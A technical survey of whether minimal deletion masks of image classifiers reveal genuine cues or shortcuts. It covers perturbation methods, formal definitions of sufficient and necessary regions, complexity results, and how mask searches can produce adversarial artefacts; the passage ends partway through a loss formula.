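# Do minimal deletion explanations of image classifiers reveal genuine cues or shortcuts?

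## Deletion explanations, genuine cues and shortcuts

A deletion explanation is a small region of an image whose removal sharply lowers an image classifier's confidence in its answer. An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes such as "otter" or "street sign". It learns its rule for doing so from labelled examples, and nobody writes that rule down. Researchers compute deletion explanations to recover part of the rule. If covering a dog's face makes the classifier stop answering "Pekinese", the answer depended on the face. The region may contain a real feature of the dog or something that just happened to appear with Pekinese in the training photographs, and the two kinds of region can look much alike.

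### From pixels to confidence

The network receives an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Layer after layer of arithmetic turns the grid into one number per class, the class score or logit. A last step, softmax, converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one. Class $c$ gets $e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, where $z_c$ is its score and the sum runs over all classes. The class with the largest share is the predicted label, and that share is the confidence. (Nothing guarantees that answers with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten.)

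Suppose there are only three classes, with scores 5, 2 and 1, which gives the first class 94% confidence. If covering some region lowers its score to 3, its confidence drops to 67% and the label stays the same. Wang and Lu (2026) still count this as reliance in *Inference Dynamics*, because they define a cue as evidence for a class if removing it lowers the class's score, whether or not the label changes.

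Confidence can also fall while the first score stays the same. If the second score rises from 2 to 5, the first class drops to just under 50%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. So a fall in confidence does not prove that the region held evidence for the answer, since the edit may have added evidence for another class.

### Removing part of an image

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) defines a mask $m$ that gives every pixel $u$ a value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the original pixel $x(u)$, a value of 0 replaces it with a filler, and values in between mix the two. If the filler is a constant colour $\mu$, the edited pixel is $m(u)x(u) + (1-m(u))\mu$. A deletion mask marks the pixels to remove, here those with values near 0. The removal operator is the rule that determines the filler. Fong and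 Vedaldi tried an average colour, random noise and a strong blur.

Most models cannot run on part of an image, so deleted regions must be filled with something, as *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) explains. The paper classifies 26 existing methods by three choices: how to remove features, which model output to examine, and how to summarize the effect. No filler is neutral, however. Covert and colleagues note that blurring hardly changes large, smooth objects such as mountains. A filler can also add evidence. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, warn that a plain green patch may suggest grass and so raise the score of animals that often stand in it, such as giraffes.

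A region is necessary if removing it from the full image changes the label or pushes confidence below a set level. It is sufficient if the classifier keeps its prediction, or a set level of confidence, when everything else is removed. Fong and Vedaldi call these tests the deletion game and the preservation game, while Dabkowski and Gal refer to the smallest destroying region and the smallest sufficient region.

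The sufficient region and the destroying region can look quite different on a single picture. In a photograph of seals that Dabkowski and Gal use, the sufficient region is tiny, containing only parts of one seal's face, with whiskers. The classifier still classifies the image as a seal with over 90% confidence, though they think even a person would find the animal hard to recognise from so little. The destroying region is much larger, which makes sense because the photograph shows more than one seal and any face left visible could be enough for the classification. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports the opposite as the general pattern, with deletion masks sparser than preservation masks because destroying evidence takes fewer pixels than maintaining it. Evidently neither kind of region is always smaller, and a finding about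 sufficient regions cannot be assumed to hold for necessary regions.

The literature uses "sufficient" loosely. Fong and Vedaldi call a dog's face and the upper half of a truck "minimally sufficient parts", although the masks came from the deletion game, which only tests whether the score falls. A region is minimal if no smaller part of it passes the same test, and an image may have several minimal regions of different sizes.

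### Shortcuts and Clever Hans

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world ones. Their toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller, so the data did not favour the intended rule of classifying by shape.

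Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by where they work. Some rules fail even on the training images, and others work on those but fail on new images from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails when the test images differ systematically from the training images (a distribution shift), while the intended solution still works. An ordinary benchmark splits one collection at random into training and test images, so it cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution.

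A shortcut is a feature that a mask can mark and that predicts the label in the benchmark but stops predicting it when conditions change. A genuine cue is a maskable feature that belongs to what the label names and keeps predicting the label under those changes.

An older name for this problem is Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse who seemed, around 1900, to be able to count. Hans was reading the faces of the people who questioned him, and could not answer when he couldn't see them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name to image classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The stock example is a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the competition that supplied the pictures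 had overlooked the tags for many years.

Current usage mostly merges the terms. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, treat them all as names for one problem and complain that each research community mainly cites its own work. They distinguish causally relevant features, which a model should rely on, from confounders, which merely accompany the label. They also explain that the fault stays hidden because validation and test images often contain the same misleading correlation as the training images, so accuracy stays high until the classifier is used in a new environment.

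*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations, which are in the data, from shortcuts, which exist only once a model relies on such a correlation. Copyright tags, for example, do no harm to a classifier that ignores them. Deletion masks are useful here because they give evidence about whether a model relies on the correlation, which inspecting the dataset cannot show.

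### Three questions about one region

People who look at a mask tend to treat three questions as one. The first is whether the classifier used the region. This is a question of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the classifier's output depends on. The second is whether the region lies where a person would point, which is called plausibility. The third is whether the cue would still work in a new setting, which neither term covers.

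Fong and Vedaldi examine a photograph of a jar of sauce and a spoon, labeled "chocolate sauce" in ImageNet, a large benchmark collection. The deletion mask falls on the spoon. When they edited the image by hand, covering the spoon lowered the score more than covering the jar. The mask is therefore faithful in that comparison, but it is hardly plausible, since most people would point at the sauce. They also looked through some of the class's images and found more spoons than jars, which suggests that the network learned to rely on spoons because photographers often included them. The network may well fail on a jar on a supermarket shelf, but that is a guess until someone tests it on images of sauce without spoons.

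A mask can also fall squarely on the object yet have little to do with the output. Writing about language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) think this may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of how the program reached it. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need one. Scores that count how many important pixels fall inside a human-drawn outline of the object therefore measure only plausibility, and *EvalAttAI* (2023) warns that such scores can mislead.

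People also don't always agree on the regions an explanation should be compared with. Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, asked three experts to mark the regions that make a photograph an instance of a type of composition, such as "rule of thirds" or "pattern". The average Dice score between pairs of experts, which measures overlap from 0 to 1, was 0.95 for rule of thirds but only 0.53 for pattern. Composition is an unusual thing to label, and people would probably agree more on the location of an object such as an otter.

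### When the background is a fair clue

It is hard to say whether context is a genuine cue or a shortcut. Classifiers that learn cows from pictures of pastures can miss a cow on a beach, and Geirhos and colleagues mention one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Yet cows do stand on grass, and people also use context. They recognise objects faster in expected surroundings, but unexpected surroundings impair their recognition much less than that of classifiers.

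*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the example of telling waterbirds from landbirds. Water in the background predicts a waterbird in the world as well as in the dataset, unlike a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures by an accident of collection. The correlation with water is spurious if the task is to sort birds by their own features, but if the task is to sort them by habitat, the water is relevant and the birds' features are spurious. The pixels and any mask over them are the same for both tasks.

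Whether a cue is "genuine" depends on the intended task, and researchers do not agree on how to judge it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers to find out why researchers object to spurious correlations. The objection was that the correlation fails to generalise in 44% of papers, that it is irrelevant to the task in 36%, that it does harm in 28%, and that a human would not use it in 18%, with some papers counted more than once. Only 4% used a causal definition, which is what "spurious" means in statistics. Causation would not settle the matter anyway. The tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one predicts the other quite well even though neither causes the other.

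Whether part of an image counts as relevant also depends on the list of labels. Bell and Wang show an ImageNet photograph, labelled "tench", of a man holding up a fish he has caught. His hands are a large part of what the photograph is about, but they count as irrelevant because the list has no entry for "angler" or "person".

Appealing to generalisation helps only if one specifies the conditions under which a cue must hold. Bell and Wang observe that no correlation survives every conceivable change, so requiring this would make every cue spurious. A background might still predict the class in photographs from another city but not in those from another continent. Even a cue that stays reliable where the classifier is used may not be genuine. A well-known pneumonia classifier for chest X-rays picked up the metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token differed between hospitals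 and so indicated how common pneumonia was at each. The classifier did poorly at new hospitals, but few doctors would want it even at the old ones, since the token carries no information about the patient's lungs.

This leaves some cues that are neither clearly shortcuts nor clearly genuine. A background can reliably predict the label without being part of the labelled object. Skin texture is part of an elephant, but the standard networks that Geirhos and colleagues discuss classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Any judgment that a region is a shortcut or a genuine cue must therefore specify the task and the range of conditions it covers.

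### Two readings of concentrated evidence

Evidence is concentrated when a very small region is enough to destroy or sustain a prediction. Fong and Vedaldi recognized from the start that a region found by the deletion game could be a "minimal salient part and/or spurious correlation".

One interpretation is that the region is small because the classifier has found the part that distinguishes the object. Fong and Vedaldi provide some support for this. They compared how strongly their deletion masks covered eyes and feet in 3,558 ImageNet photographs from 76 animal classes, and eyes were more important on average in every class. Faces are a sensible place to look when telling animals apart. However, the comparison is based on removing parts of the image, so it doesn't show whether eyes would remain a reliable cue in other settings.

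The other reading is that the classifier relies on one brittle signal and would fail without it. Geirhos and colleagues cite extreme cases, in which decision rules depend on a single predictive pixel and use no other evidence.

*Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025), a study of sufficient regions, gives one example of an apparent genuine cue and one of an apparent shortcut. In the first, about 2% of the pixels, mostly an otter's face and fur, are enough to keep the label "otter" with high confidence. In the second, the mask for a dog includes its leash, which the study attributes to shortcut learning because dogs in the data often wear one. That explanation is likely, but confirming it would require testing the classifier on dogs without leashes and leashes without dogs. The otter example needs similar tests, because the mask's location only makes the explanation plausible,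 and its small size is partly due to the method's heavy penalty on area. If the face is a genuine cue, it should still support the label when the otter is in a bathtub.

Both readings also assume that the region's content mattered. Dabkowski and Gal produced a mask that changes a photograph of a tabby cat almost invisibly, yet stops the classifier from recognising the cat. This mask marks neither a genuine cue nor a shortcut.

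## What the definitions alone imply about small masks

Some limits on what a small mask can show follow from the definitions alone, so they apply to any classifier and any photograph. Deriving them requires exact definitions of "sufficient" and "necessary" and an example small enough to check by hand.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete regions

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines three kinds of region using only the labels a classifier gives to edited images. In slightly simpler notation than the paper's, let $P$ be all the pixels of an image, and choose one filler. For any set of pixels $S$, let $f(S)=1$ if the classifier still gives the original label when filler covers every pixel outside $S$, and $f(S)=0$ otherwise.

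- A sufficient explanation is a minimal set $S$ with $f(S)=1$.
- A necessary explanation is a minimal set $S$ with $f(P \setminus S)=0$, where $P \setminus S$ is everything outside $S$.
- A complete explanation is a minimal set that passes both tests.

Deletion masks are meant to identify necessary explanations. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, ResNet50, a widely used network, labels a photograph "ladybug". Removing the complete explanation changes the label to "leaf beetle".

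These tests check only the top label, so a region can pass with very little confidence. ResNet50 labels another photograph "washbasin" with 60% confidence. It gives the sufficient explanation the same label with only 4% confidence, which is possible because hundreds of other classes share the remaining 96%. Kelly and Chockler therefore add a threshold $\delta$, the minimum share of the original confidence that a region must retain. A larger region that is complete under such a threshold raises the confidence to about 76%, higher than for the whole photograph. They had to add pixels until the region covered 82% of the image to lower the confidence to exactly 60%.

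The definitions work badly when a label means that something is absent. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, note that if the classifier gives the original label to a fully masked image, the only sufficient explanation is the empty set. There may then be no necessary explanation, since removing everything leaves the label unchanged. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, face a related difficulty with brain scans. Masking is a sensible way to find the basis for the label "tumour", but it is of little use for "no tumour". For scans labelled "no tumour", they look for a small change that would switch the classifier's label to "tumour".

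### The logical versions

Researchers who treat classifiers as logical formulas use a similar pair of notions. Suppose an image has feature values $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and the classifier $\kappa$ gives it the label $c$. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features $X$ that guarantees the label:

$$\forall x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

In words, every possible input that agrees with the image on $X$ gets the label $c$. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set $Y$ in which at least one change alters the label:

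$$\exists x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} x_i = v_i\Big] \wedge \kappa(x) \neq c$$

Masking replaces pixels with one filler, whereas the logical definitions cover every possible value. If deleting a region changes the label, the region must contain a contrastive explanation, because the filler is one of those values. That explanation may be much smaller than the region, because the definitions also allow invisible changes to a few pixels.

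Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, stress that a contrastive explanation makes a different prediction possible but does not guarantee it. They define a stronger kind that sets some features to new values and holds certain others fixed, which guarantees a different label whatever values the remaining features take. A deletion mask that has been shown to change the label with a single filler meets only the weaker standard, because another filler might not change it.

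Abductive explanations correspond to sufficient regions and contrastive explanations to necessary ones, but Kelly and Chockler also give a proof that contrastive explanations are equivalent to sufficient ones. The proof makes sense if one starts from the blank image, where restoring a sufficient region changes the answer. If one starts from the real photograph, removing a necessary region changes the answer, and they label a contrastive explanation "necessary" in one caption.

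### More of the picture can change the label

A classifier is monotonic if, whenever some pixels of a photograph are enough for a label such as "ladybug", those pixels plus any others from the same photograph are also enough. Formally, if $f(S)=1$, then $f(T)=1$ for every larger set $T$ that contains $S$. It seems obvious that classifiers have this property.

Image classifiers are not monotonic, so adding more of the original image to a sufficient region can change the label. ResNet50 labeled both the whole ladybug photograph and its sufficient explanation "ladybug", but when Kelly and Chockler added a few more of the photograph's pixels to the explanation, the label changed to "eft", a young newt. (The caption gives the number added as 10 and the text as 20, out of about 50,000 pixels in the image.) The extra pixels presumably resemble part of a newt when nearly everything around them is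 blank.

A region that is sufficient against a blank background may stop being sufficient when more of the original image is restored. Kelly and Chockler offer a stricter definition, the multi-context sufficient explanation, which must preserve the label under every masking in a given set. If the set covers every possible replacement, the definition is the same as that of an abductive explanation. They see no natural way to extend necessary explanations similarly.

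### Why the two kinds of region overlap

For a monotonic classifier, every sufficient region shares at least one pixel with every necessary region. Kelly and Chockler prove this by contradiction. If a sufficient region $S$ and a necessary region $D$ had no pixel in common, removing $D$ would change the label, by the definition of necessary. But all of $S$ would still be visible, so a monotonic classifier would have to keep the label.

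The same argument works for any classifier if the sufficient region keeps the label under every partial masking of the rest. If neither condition holds, the two regions may not overlap at all. In the ladybug example, removing everything except the sufficient region and the few added pixels changes the label to "eft", even though none of the removed pixels belong to the sufficient region.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove a stronger result for the logical versions, building on 1980s work on diagnosing faults. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. They show that the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations, and vice versa, so the full list of either kind determines the full list of the other. This result holds for every classifier,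 because fixing additional features can never undo a guarantee. For masking with one filler, it holds if the classifier is monotonic. A deletion then succeeds exactly when it damages every region that could have sustained the label by itself.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) reports a related result, that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. The full sets of abductive and contrastive explanations therefore cover the same features but group them differently, and a single mask shows only one of these groups.

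### Minimal regions, smallest regions and the cost of finding them

A minimal region need not be the smallest. Suppose a classifier answers "duck" whenever the beak is visible, or the eye and a wing together. Then {beak} and {eye, wing} are both minimal sufficient regions, but {beak} is the smallest. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call minimal sets "subset-minimal" and the smallest sets "cardinally-minimal". Every cardinally-minimal set is also subset-minimal.

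An image can also have many minimal regions. If a classifier assigns a label exactly when at least five of ten patches are visible, there are 252 minimal sufficient regions of five patches each and 210 minimal necessary regions of six. A program that outputs one mask shows only one of these regions, and the definition gives no reason to prefer it to the others.

One way to find a minimal sufficient region is to start from the whole image and remove one pixel at a time for as long as the label stays the same. This works for a monotonic classifier. Bassan and colleagues prove that it can fail on single predictions when the label must stay the same with a given probability under random replacements, because that probability is not monotonic. It can also fail with a single filler. For example, a classifier might answer "duck" for the beak alone, and for the beak, eye and water together, but not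 for any two of the three. If the search starts from all three patches, removing any one changes the label, so it stops there without finding that the beak alone is sufficient.

Checking a finished mask for minimality is hard for the same reason. One run of the classifier shows whether the region is sufficient, but some much smaller part of it might work too. A 224 by 224 pixel image has $2^{50176}$ subsets, a number with more than 15,000 digits, and even a coarse grid of 49 patches has about 563 trillion. Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a region is a sufficient explanation is co-NP-complete. A smaller region that works would quickly refute a claim of minimality, but nobody knows an efficient general method for ruling such regions out. Kelly and Chockler extend this result to necessary and complete explanations.

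Finding the smallest region is computationally hard too. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that, for neural networks with one fixed filler, finding the smallest sufficient region is NP-complete and even roughly approximating its size is NP-hard. The problem is harder still if the region must keep the label under every replacement within a set distance. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies the logical versions for networks with yes-or-no inputs. Finding the smallest change that alters the answer is NP-complete, while finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the answer belongs to a class that most theorists believe is harder. The second problem is thought to be harder because a guarantee has to cover every case, whereas one example is enough to prove that a change works.

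These are worst-case results, and practical programs such as ReX, the search tool of Chockler and colleagues, do find small regions. But they usually cannot prove that no smaller region would work. The size of a published mask is therefore an upper bound on the size of the smallest region that works, and a large mask may just mean that the search stopped early.

### Four rules for one photograph

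In a photograph of a waterbird cut into patches, the four patches that matter here show the beak, the eye and two areas of water. Each of four hypothetical classifiers answers "waterbird" by one simple rule. None of them treats the filler as a beak, an eye or water, so all four are monotonic. If the task is to recognise birds by their own features, the rules about the beak and eye use genuine cues and the rules about water use shortcuts.

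Under "beak AND eye", removing either the beak or the eye changes the answer. Neither patch is enough to keep the label by itself, so the only minimal sufficient region contains both. Under "beak OR eye", either patch is enough, so the label changes only if both are removed. The water rules work the same way.

| Rule | Minimal necessary regions | Minimal sufficient regions |
|---|---|---|
| beak AND eye | {beak}, {eye} | {beak, eye} |
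| beak OR eye | {beak, eye} | {beak}, {eye} |
| water 1 AND water 2 | {water 1}, {water 2} | {water 1, water 2} |
| water 1 OR water 2 | {water 1, water 2} | {water 1}, {water 2} |

The complete explanation is the pair of patches under every rule, so its size does not distinguish AND from OR.

Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) work through a case with the AND pattern. A classifier outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both on, or if feature 3 is on. With only feature 1 on, it outputs 0. The only abductive explanation, or sufficient set, is that features 2 and 3 are both off. Switching on either of them changes the output, so each is a contrastive set on its own.

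As the table shows, if removing one small patch destroys the label, the rest of the photograph is not enough to sustain it, so the decision has no backup outside that patch. If the classifier is not monotonic, some part of the rest might still sustain the label by itself, even though the rest as a whole does not. If the smallest deletion mask is large, the decision does have backups. For example, Chockler and colleagues found four separate sufficient regions in a photograph of a starfish. The classifier's confidence falls slowly as they delete pixels, which makes sense if any surviving region can sustain the label.

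Trained networks seem to fall between the two patterns. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) looked for minimal sufficient regions, which they defined as minimal sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the original confidence. They found several per image on average in every network they tested. They call some networks "disjunctive" because any of several small combinations of patches gives a confident answer, much like an OR. They call others "compositional" because these build their confidence from many patches jointly. Even compositional networks are not strict ANDs, since losing one patch often lowers the confidence only a little.

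The table cannot distinguish rules that use the bird from rules that use the water. Swapping "beak" with "water 1" and "eye" with "water 2" turns each bird rule into a water rule with regions of exactly the same sizes. The swap also works for more complicated rules, as long as the patches have equal areas. The definitions depend only on which pixels stay and what label comes out, not on what the pixels depict or whether the rule would still work on a photograph from somewhere else. Any score that depends only on the size of minimal regions must therefore give the same result for a genuine cue and for a shortcut with the same structure.

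Treating small masks as a warning sign would therefore misjudge both examples. It would flag "beak AND eye", which uses two real features of the bird, and pass "water 1 OR water 2", which uses no features of the bird, because either patch of water is enough on its own.

The location of a mask helps distinguish genuine cues from shortcuts, but a single mask can mislead. Under the mixed rule "beak AND water 1", the minimal deletion masks are {beak} and {water 1}. A program that returns only {beak} has found a necessary region that is also a genuine cue, but its output doesn't show that the classifier also needs the water. The sufficient region for this rule contains both patches, so it reveals the reliance on water. Under "beak OR water 1", the minimal deletion mask contains both patches, while a program that looks for sufficient regions might return only the beak.

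Mask size also depends on the cutoff below which a prediction counts as destroyed. Suppose the beak contributes 3 points of evidence, the eye 2 and each of two water patches 1, for a total of 7. If the cutoff is 4, the smallest deletion masks have two patches. If the cutoff is 6, removing either the beak or the eye is enough, but the smallest sufficient region grows from two patches to three. Two studies of the same classifier can therefore report different mask sizes only because they chose different cutoffs.

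### Whether size could still be a clue in practice

Small deletion masks could still be a warning sign in real classifiers. The four rules show that genuine cues and shortcuts can produce masks of the same size, but not how often each produces a small one. A bird has a beak, eyes, feathers and feet, so a network that relies on the bird may usually have other cues left when one is deleted, while a copyright tag is a single object in one corner. If training tends to produce networks like this, small deletion masks will be more common among decisions that depend on shortcuts.

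That seems plausible for tags, but less so for backgrounds. Water or grass can fill half a photograph, and if a network relies on it, the prediction may not change until most of it is deleted, so these shortcuts would produce large masks. The correlation could therefore be positive in one dataset and negative in another.

Even if small masks do correlate with shortcuts, a small mask might be weak evidence about a single image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a classifier's decisions depend on a shortcut, and that small masks occur in 60% of those decisions and 30% of the others. A small mask then raises the probability of a shortcut from 10% to about 18%. That might help in choosing which images to inspect first, but more than four in five small masks would still come from decisions that don't depend on a shortcut.

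Some evidence on sufficient regions is indirectly relevant. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared 15 image classifiers and found that larger models tend to have smaller minimal sufficient regions, which they think may indicate overfitting. They also found that misclassified images have larger regions than correctly classified ones, which would be surprising if small regions were a general sign of unreliable decisions. Neither finding settles the question about shortcuts, because a classifier that uses a shortcut gets most benchmark images right. The findings also do not carry over directly to deletion masks, since in the four-rule example the rules with small sufficient regions are the ones with large necessary regions.

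A direct test would need classifiers whose cues researchers already know, for instance because they planted the shortcut. They could then compare the sizes of deletion masks for decisions that use the shortcut and decisions that do not. They would have to keep the filler, the search method and the cutoff the same, because each can change the size of a mask by itself.

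## How minimal masks are computed

No program can test every region of a photograph, so each method searches only some regions and is designed to favour certain kinds. The resulting mask depends on these design choices as well as on the classifier.

Most programs search for a minimal mask in one of two ways. Some treat the mask as a grid of adjustable numbers and use the network's gradients to improve them all at once. Others hide whole blocks of the image, check which label the network assigns, and subdivide the blocks that matter.

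### Gradient search for a deletion mask

Fong and Vedaldi write the deletion game as a minimisation problem. The mask $m$ is 1 where a pixel stays and 0 where filler replaces it, $\Phi(x_0; m)$ is the edited version of the photograph $x_0$, and $f_c$ is the confidence in the original class $c$:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

The first term measures how much the mask removes, and the second is the confidence that remains. The weight $\lambda$ sets how far confidence must fall to justify each deleted pixel. If $\lambda$ is 0.0001 per pixel, deleting 1,000 pixels adds 0.1 to the first term, so it lowers the total only if confidence falls by more than 10 percentage points. Minimising $\lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$ instead gives the preservation game, which is used to find a sufficient region.

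The gradient measures how a slight change in each mask value affects the total. The program moves every value a little in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats this 300 times. It starts from a blurred disc in the centre of the picture, where photographers usually put their subject. The disc is just large enough to have 99% of the effect of blurring the whole picture.

Gradient descent stops at a mask that small adjustments no longer improve much, but a smaller one may exist elsewhere. Fong and Vedaldi drew boxes around their masks and around the heat maps of other methods, then blurred the contents. The boxes around their masks were the smallest on average for the same loss of confidence, so the masks were small by the standards of 2017, but not necessarily minimal. Many mask values also end up between 0 and 1, so someone has to choose a cutoff to get a definite region.

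### Masks that work like an adversarial attack

An adversarial example is an image with a small, often invisible change computed to make a classifier fail. Computing one is much like searching for a deletion mask, since both follow the gradient towards lower confidence while keeping the change small. If every pixel has its own mask value, the search can easily produce an adversarial change instead of locating a feature.

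The area penalty does not prevent this, because it adds up how much is removed from each pixel instead of counting the pixels changed. In a 224 by 224 image, fading every pixel by 2% incurs the same penalty as deleting about 1,000 pixels completely. The nearly invisible mask that stopped a classifier from recognising a tabby cat relied on small changes of this kind.

Fong and Vedaldi show two masks computed for GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier. One added swirls along the rim of a cup, and the other left a pole intact but added sharp artefacts to the sky. Anyone who looked only at the second mask's position might conclude that the network recognises poles by the sky behind them.

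Searches for sufficient regions can go wrong in a similar way. In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) ran one without a smoothness constraint on a photograph of a barn. The pixels it kept formed an artificial barn, with edges that are not in the photograph. The classifier still labeled the image "barn", partly because of this artificial shape.

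To discourage such masks, Fong and Vedaldi changed the objective to

$$\min_m \; \lambda_1 \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x_0(\cdot-\tau); m))\big]$$

The middle term, called total variation, penalizes differences between neighbouring mask values. With $\beta = 3$, it penalizes abrupt changes more than gradual ones. A jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while four steps of a quarter add about 0.06 in total. The last term averages the confidence over random shifts $\tau$ of a few pixels, so a pattern that works only in exact alignment barely lowers this average. The mask also has only 28 by 28 values, which the program enlarges eightfold and blurs.

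They then simplified the finished masks into plain on-off shapes and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet images. Confidence fell quickly whether the filler was a blur, a constant colour or noise, although the search had used only blur. An attack tuned to one filler would probably have failed after both changes. This is good evidence about the masks on average, but it does not rule out such an attack in any single mask.

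The method also responds to attacks already in an image. Fong and Vedaldi computed masks for the false labels of 5,000 attacked images, and applying those masks restored the classifier's original label in about 41% of cases. Masks for attacked images looked abnormal, and a second classifier distinguished them from masks for clean images with 93.6% accuracy.

### What smoothness hides

Smoothness makes attacks harder, but it also limits the detail a mask can show. Each of the 28 by 28 mask values controls roughly an 8 by 8 block of pixels, and the blur spreads its effect further. The mask therefore cannot isolate a whisker or the thin letters of a copyright tag. It produces a rounded blob around them, which would look much the same if the classifier had used the fur or the paper beside them.

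Fong and Vedaldi found that their method did badly on very small objects, which they attribute to the area and smoothness penalties. On COCO photographs of everyday scenes, the strongest point of the mask fell on the named object 37% of the time. A much simpler method, which slides a blurred disc across the picture and records how far confidence falls, scored 45%. Both methods remove evidence by blurring, so the removal operator is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the test measures plausibility, and a mask that misses the object could still be faithful.

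Dabkowski and Gal found that searching for a mask separately on each image requires a large smoothness penalty to avoid adversarial artifacts, and that the resulting masks are blurry and imprecise. They also think these masks fit the individual image too closely to represent the classifier's general behaviour.

### Fixing the area in advance

Another problem with adding penalties together is that confidence, area and smoothness have no common unit. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, point out that different weights give different masks, with no clear way to compare them. They fix the share $a$ of the image that the mask may keep, and look for the best mask of that size:

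$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \lVert m \rVert_1 = a|\Omega|} \Phi(m \otimes x)$$

Here $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels, $m \otimes x$ is the photograph with everything outside the mask blurred, and $\Phi$ is the class score before softmax. The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains only masks that change gradually from pixel to pixel. By default, the program looks for a sufficient region. The deletion version minimises $\Phi((1-m) \otimes x)$, and a hybrid version maximises the difference between the two scores.

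To enforce the target area, the program sorts the mask values and penalises any difference from a list of zeros followed by as many ones as that area requires. To keep the mask smooth, it spreads each value into a soft-edged disc and gives each pixel roughly the largest value that reaches it. This leaves the centre of a small mark at nearly full strength, whereas ordinary blurring would fade the mark to grey.

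The program repeats the search for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image and reports the smallest area that reaches the original score. Plotting the score against area shows more than a single mask does. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole photograph, and deleting about 20% lowered the score almost as much as blurring all of it.

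Fong and colleagues call the reported mask extremal because no smaller mask reaches the same score. That is true only among smooth masks, and only if the search found the best mask at every size, which gradient search cannot guarantee. The reported area also depends on the list of areas tried. With the default list, a reported area of 5% could mean that 5% was needed or that 0.5% would have been enough.

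Fong and colleagues also tested whether scores rise with mask size, looking only at areas below the reported one, and found that they did for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. This is compatible with the ladybug that became an "eft" when more of the photograph was visible, because they compared the best mask at each size, while the ladybug example added particular pixels to one region. With the default areas, an image whose reported area is 5% or 10% also passes automatically, because there are no two smaller areas to compare.

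One of their checks tests whether smooth masks ignore the classifier. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and the masks of the hybrid version changed markedly. So where these masks fall depends on what the network has learned, even though the method determines their smooth outlines.

### One mask for both tests, and networks that draw masks

A region can be sufficient and still tell a person very little, like the scrap of seal's face that people can hardly recognise. Dabkowski and Gal therefore look for a mask $M$ that is sufficient when kept and destroys the prediction when removed. If $p_{\text{keep}}$ is the confidence when only the region is visible, and $p_{\text{cut}}$ the confidence that survives its removal, they minimise

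$$-\log p_{\text{keep}} + a\, p_{\text{cut}}^{0.3} + b\, TV(M) + c\, \bar{M}$$

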